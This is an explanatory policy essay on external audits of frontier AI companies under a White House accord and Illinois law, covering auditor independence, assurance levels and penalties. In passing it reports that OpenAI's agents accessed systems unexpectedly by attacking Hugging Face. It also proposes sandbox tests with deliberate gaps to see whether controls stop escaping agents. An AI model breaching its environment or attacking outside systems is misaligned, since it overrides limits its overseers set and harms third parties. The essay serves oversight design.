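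Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes the strongest criticism of the accord, which is that it does not define who may conduct the assessments, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. Desai has a commercial interest in the accord because she runs Schellman, which sells AI assurance services, as the article discloses. Her remedies include minimum qualifications for assessors and outside review of their quality. Her criticism is correct, but Gujarat's auditors already had to be qualified, and many filed false reports anyway. Requiring qualifications would exclude amateurs and some of Schellman's cheaper competitors, but it would not give the remaining auditors a reason to be honest.

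*Frontier AI Auditing* has co-authors from several organisations that could also gain work if audits became routine. They include METR and Apollo Research, which evaluate models; UL Solutions, which tests and certifies products; and the AI Underwriting Company, which is involved in certifying AI agents. The paper nevertheless recommends safeguards against the payment problem: standard contract terms so that developers can't shop for a lenient auditor, waiting periods for people who move between developers and auditors, and a body that could strip bad auditors of their accreditation.

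Randomly assigning auditors to AI developers would be harder than assigning them to factories, because an auditor needs months to learn how a developer's systems work and few teams can test for both biological misuse and escaping agents. Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning auditors for longer than a year where learning about the client is expensive. A state could assign a team for three years and pay it from a charge on all the developers the law covers, so that the audited developer could not pressure the team by withholding a contract.

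### What they examine

The assurance levels differ mainly in how much an auditor must take on trust. At level 1, roughly the best of current practice, auditors rely heavily on information from the company and mostly examine particular systems. At level 2, they see more confidential information and assess risks across the whole company. At level 4, they could rule out major deception by the company, but levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible. *Frontier AI Auditing* recommends level 1 for advanced AI in general and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. The audits it proposes would also cover harms outside the California and New York laws, such as a model encouraging self-harm.

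In Illinois, the auditor checks whether the developer complies with the law's safety framework provisions and describes its "compliance (or lack thereof)" (quoted in DLA Piper, 2026). Cooley (2026) sees this as a possible shift in regulation from disclosure to outside verification. The size of that shift depends on how auditors interpret compliance. According to LegiScan's *IL SB0315*, a developer must "create, implement, publish, and annually update" its framework. An auditor could confirm that the document exists and is dated this year, but to check that the developer implemented it, the auditor would have to find out whether its safeguards ran all year.

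Even a thorough auditor can do little with a vague promise. An auditor can check a promise like the one in the ransomware entry of a safety case, which sets a maximum miss rate and states what result would refute it.

The accord's auditors have a vaguer job. The White House statement, quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, asks each company to hire an auditor "to monitor model safety" by 31 December 2026. By then, the companies are also to announce how they will introduce internal controls on their models in "critical areas". They have not yet fully defined these areas, IT之家 reported in *白宫超级智能工作组与六家企业会面* (2026).

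The companies have until 31 January 2027 to put minimum standards for the controls in place, so they may hire auditors a month before there is a standard to audit against. The auditors have no deadline for finishing their work, according to Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. A company could therefore meet the December deadline for hiring auditors by signing a contract.

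The statement does name one hazard, though. The controls should ensure that models "do not access digital or technical systems in unexpected ways", which is what OpenAI's agents did when they attacked Hugging Face. An auditor could test this by giving agents a difficult task in a sealed environment with a few deliberate gaps, and seeing whether the controls stop the agents that find the gaps. This would reveal more about safety than reviewing the company's policies.

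### What happens after a bad finding

Under the accord, a bad finding goes to the company's own safety team and an independent committee of its board. The companies will only "aim" to have that committee meet by the end of January. Directors can order a fix, and managers will find it harder to mislead a committee that sees the auditor's original words. But the accord is voluntary, and outside evaluators' findings have rarely led to a documented response from AI developers.

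In Illinois, only the attorney general can seek penalties. They reach $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones, according to Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI*. In Gujarat, the regulator had cut off the utilities of about one factory in ten in the year before the experiment, yet honest audits barely affected factories only slightly over the limit. Illinois's fines are small for companies of this size, so they may do little to change conduct even if the auditors are perfectly honest.

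Lawsuits could add to the pressure, since Illinois has rules on publishing audit results and a victim could cite a published finding that a safeguard did not work. But the risk of being sued also gives developers a reason to prefer narrow audits that are unlikely to find anything, so the state should not let them set the scope. Illinois could require auditors to test every safeguard that a developer relies on in its framework, on dates the developer does not choose, and to repeat the test after each promised fix.
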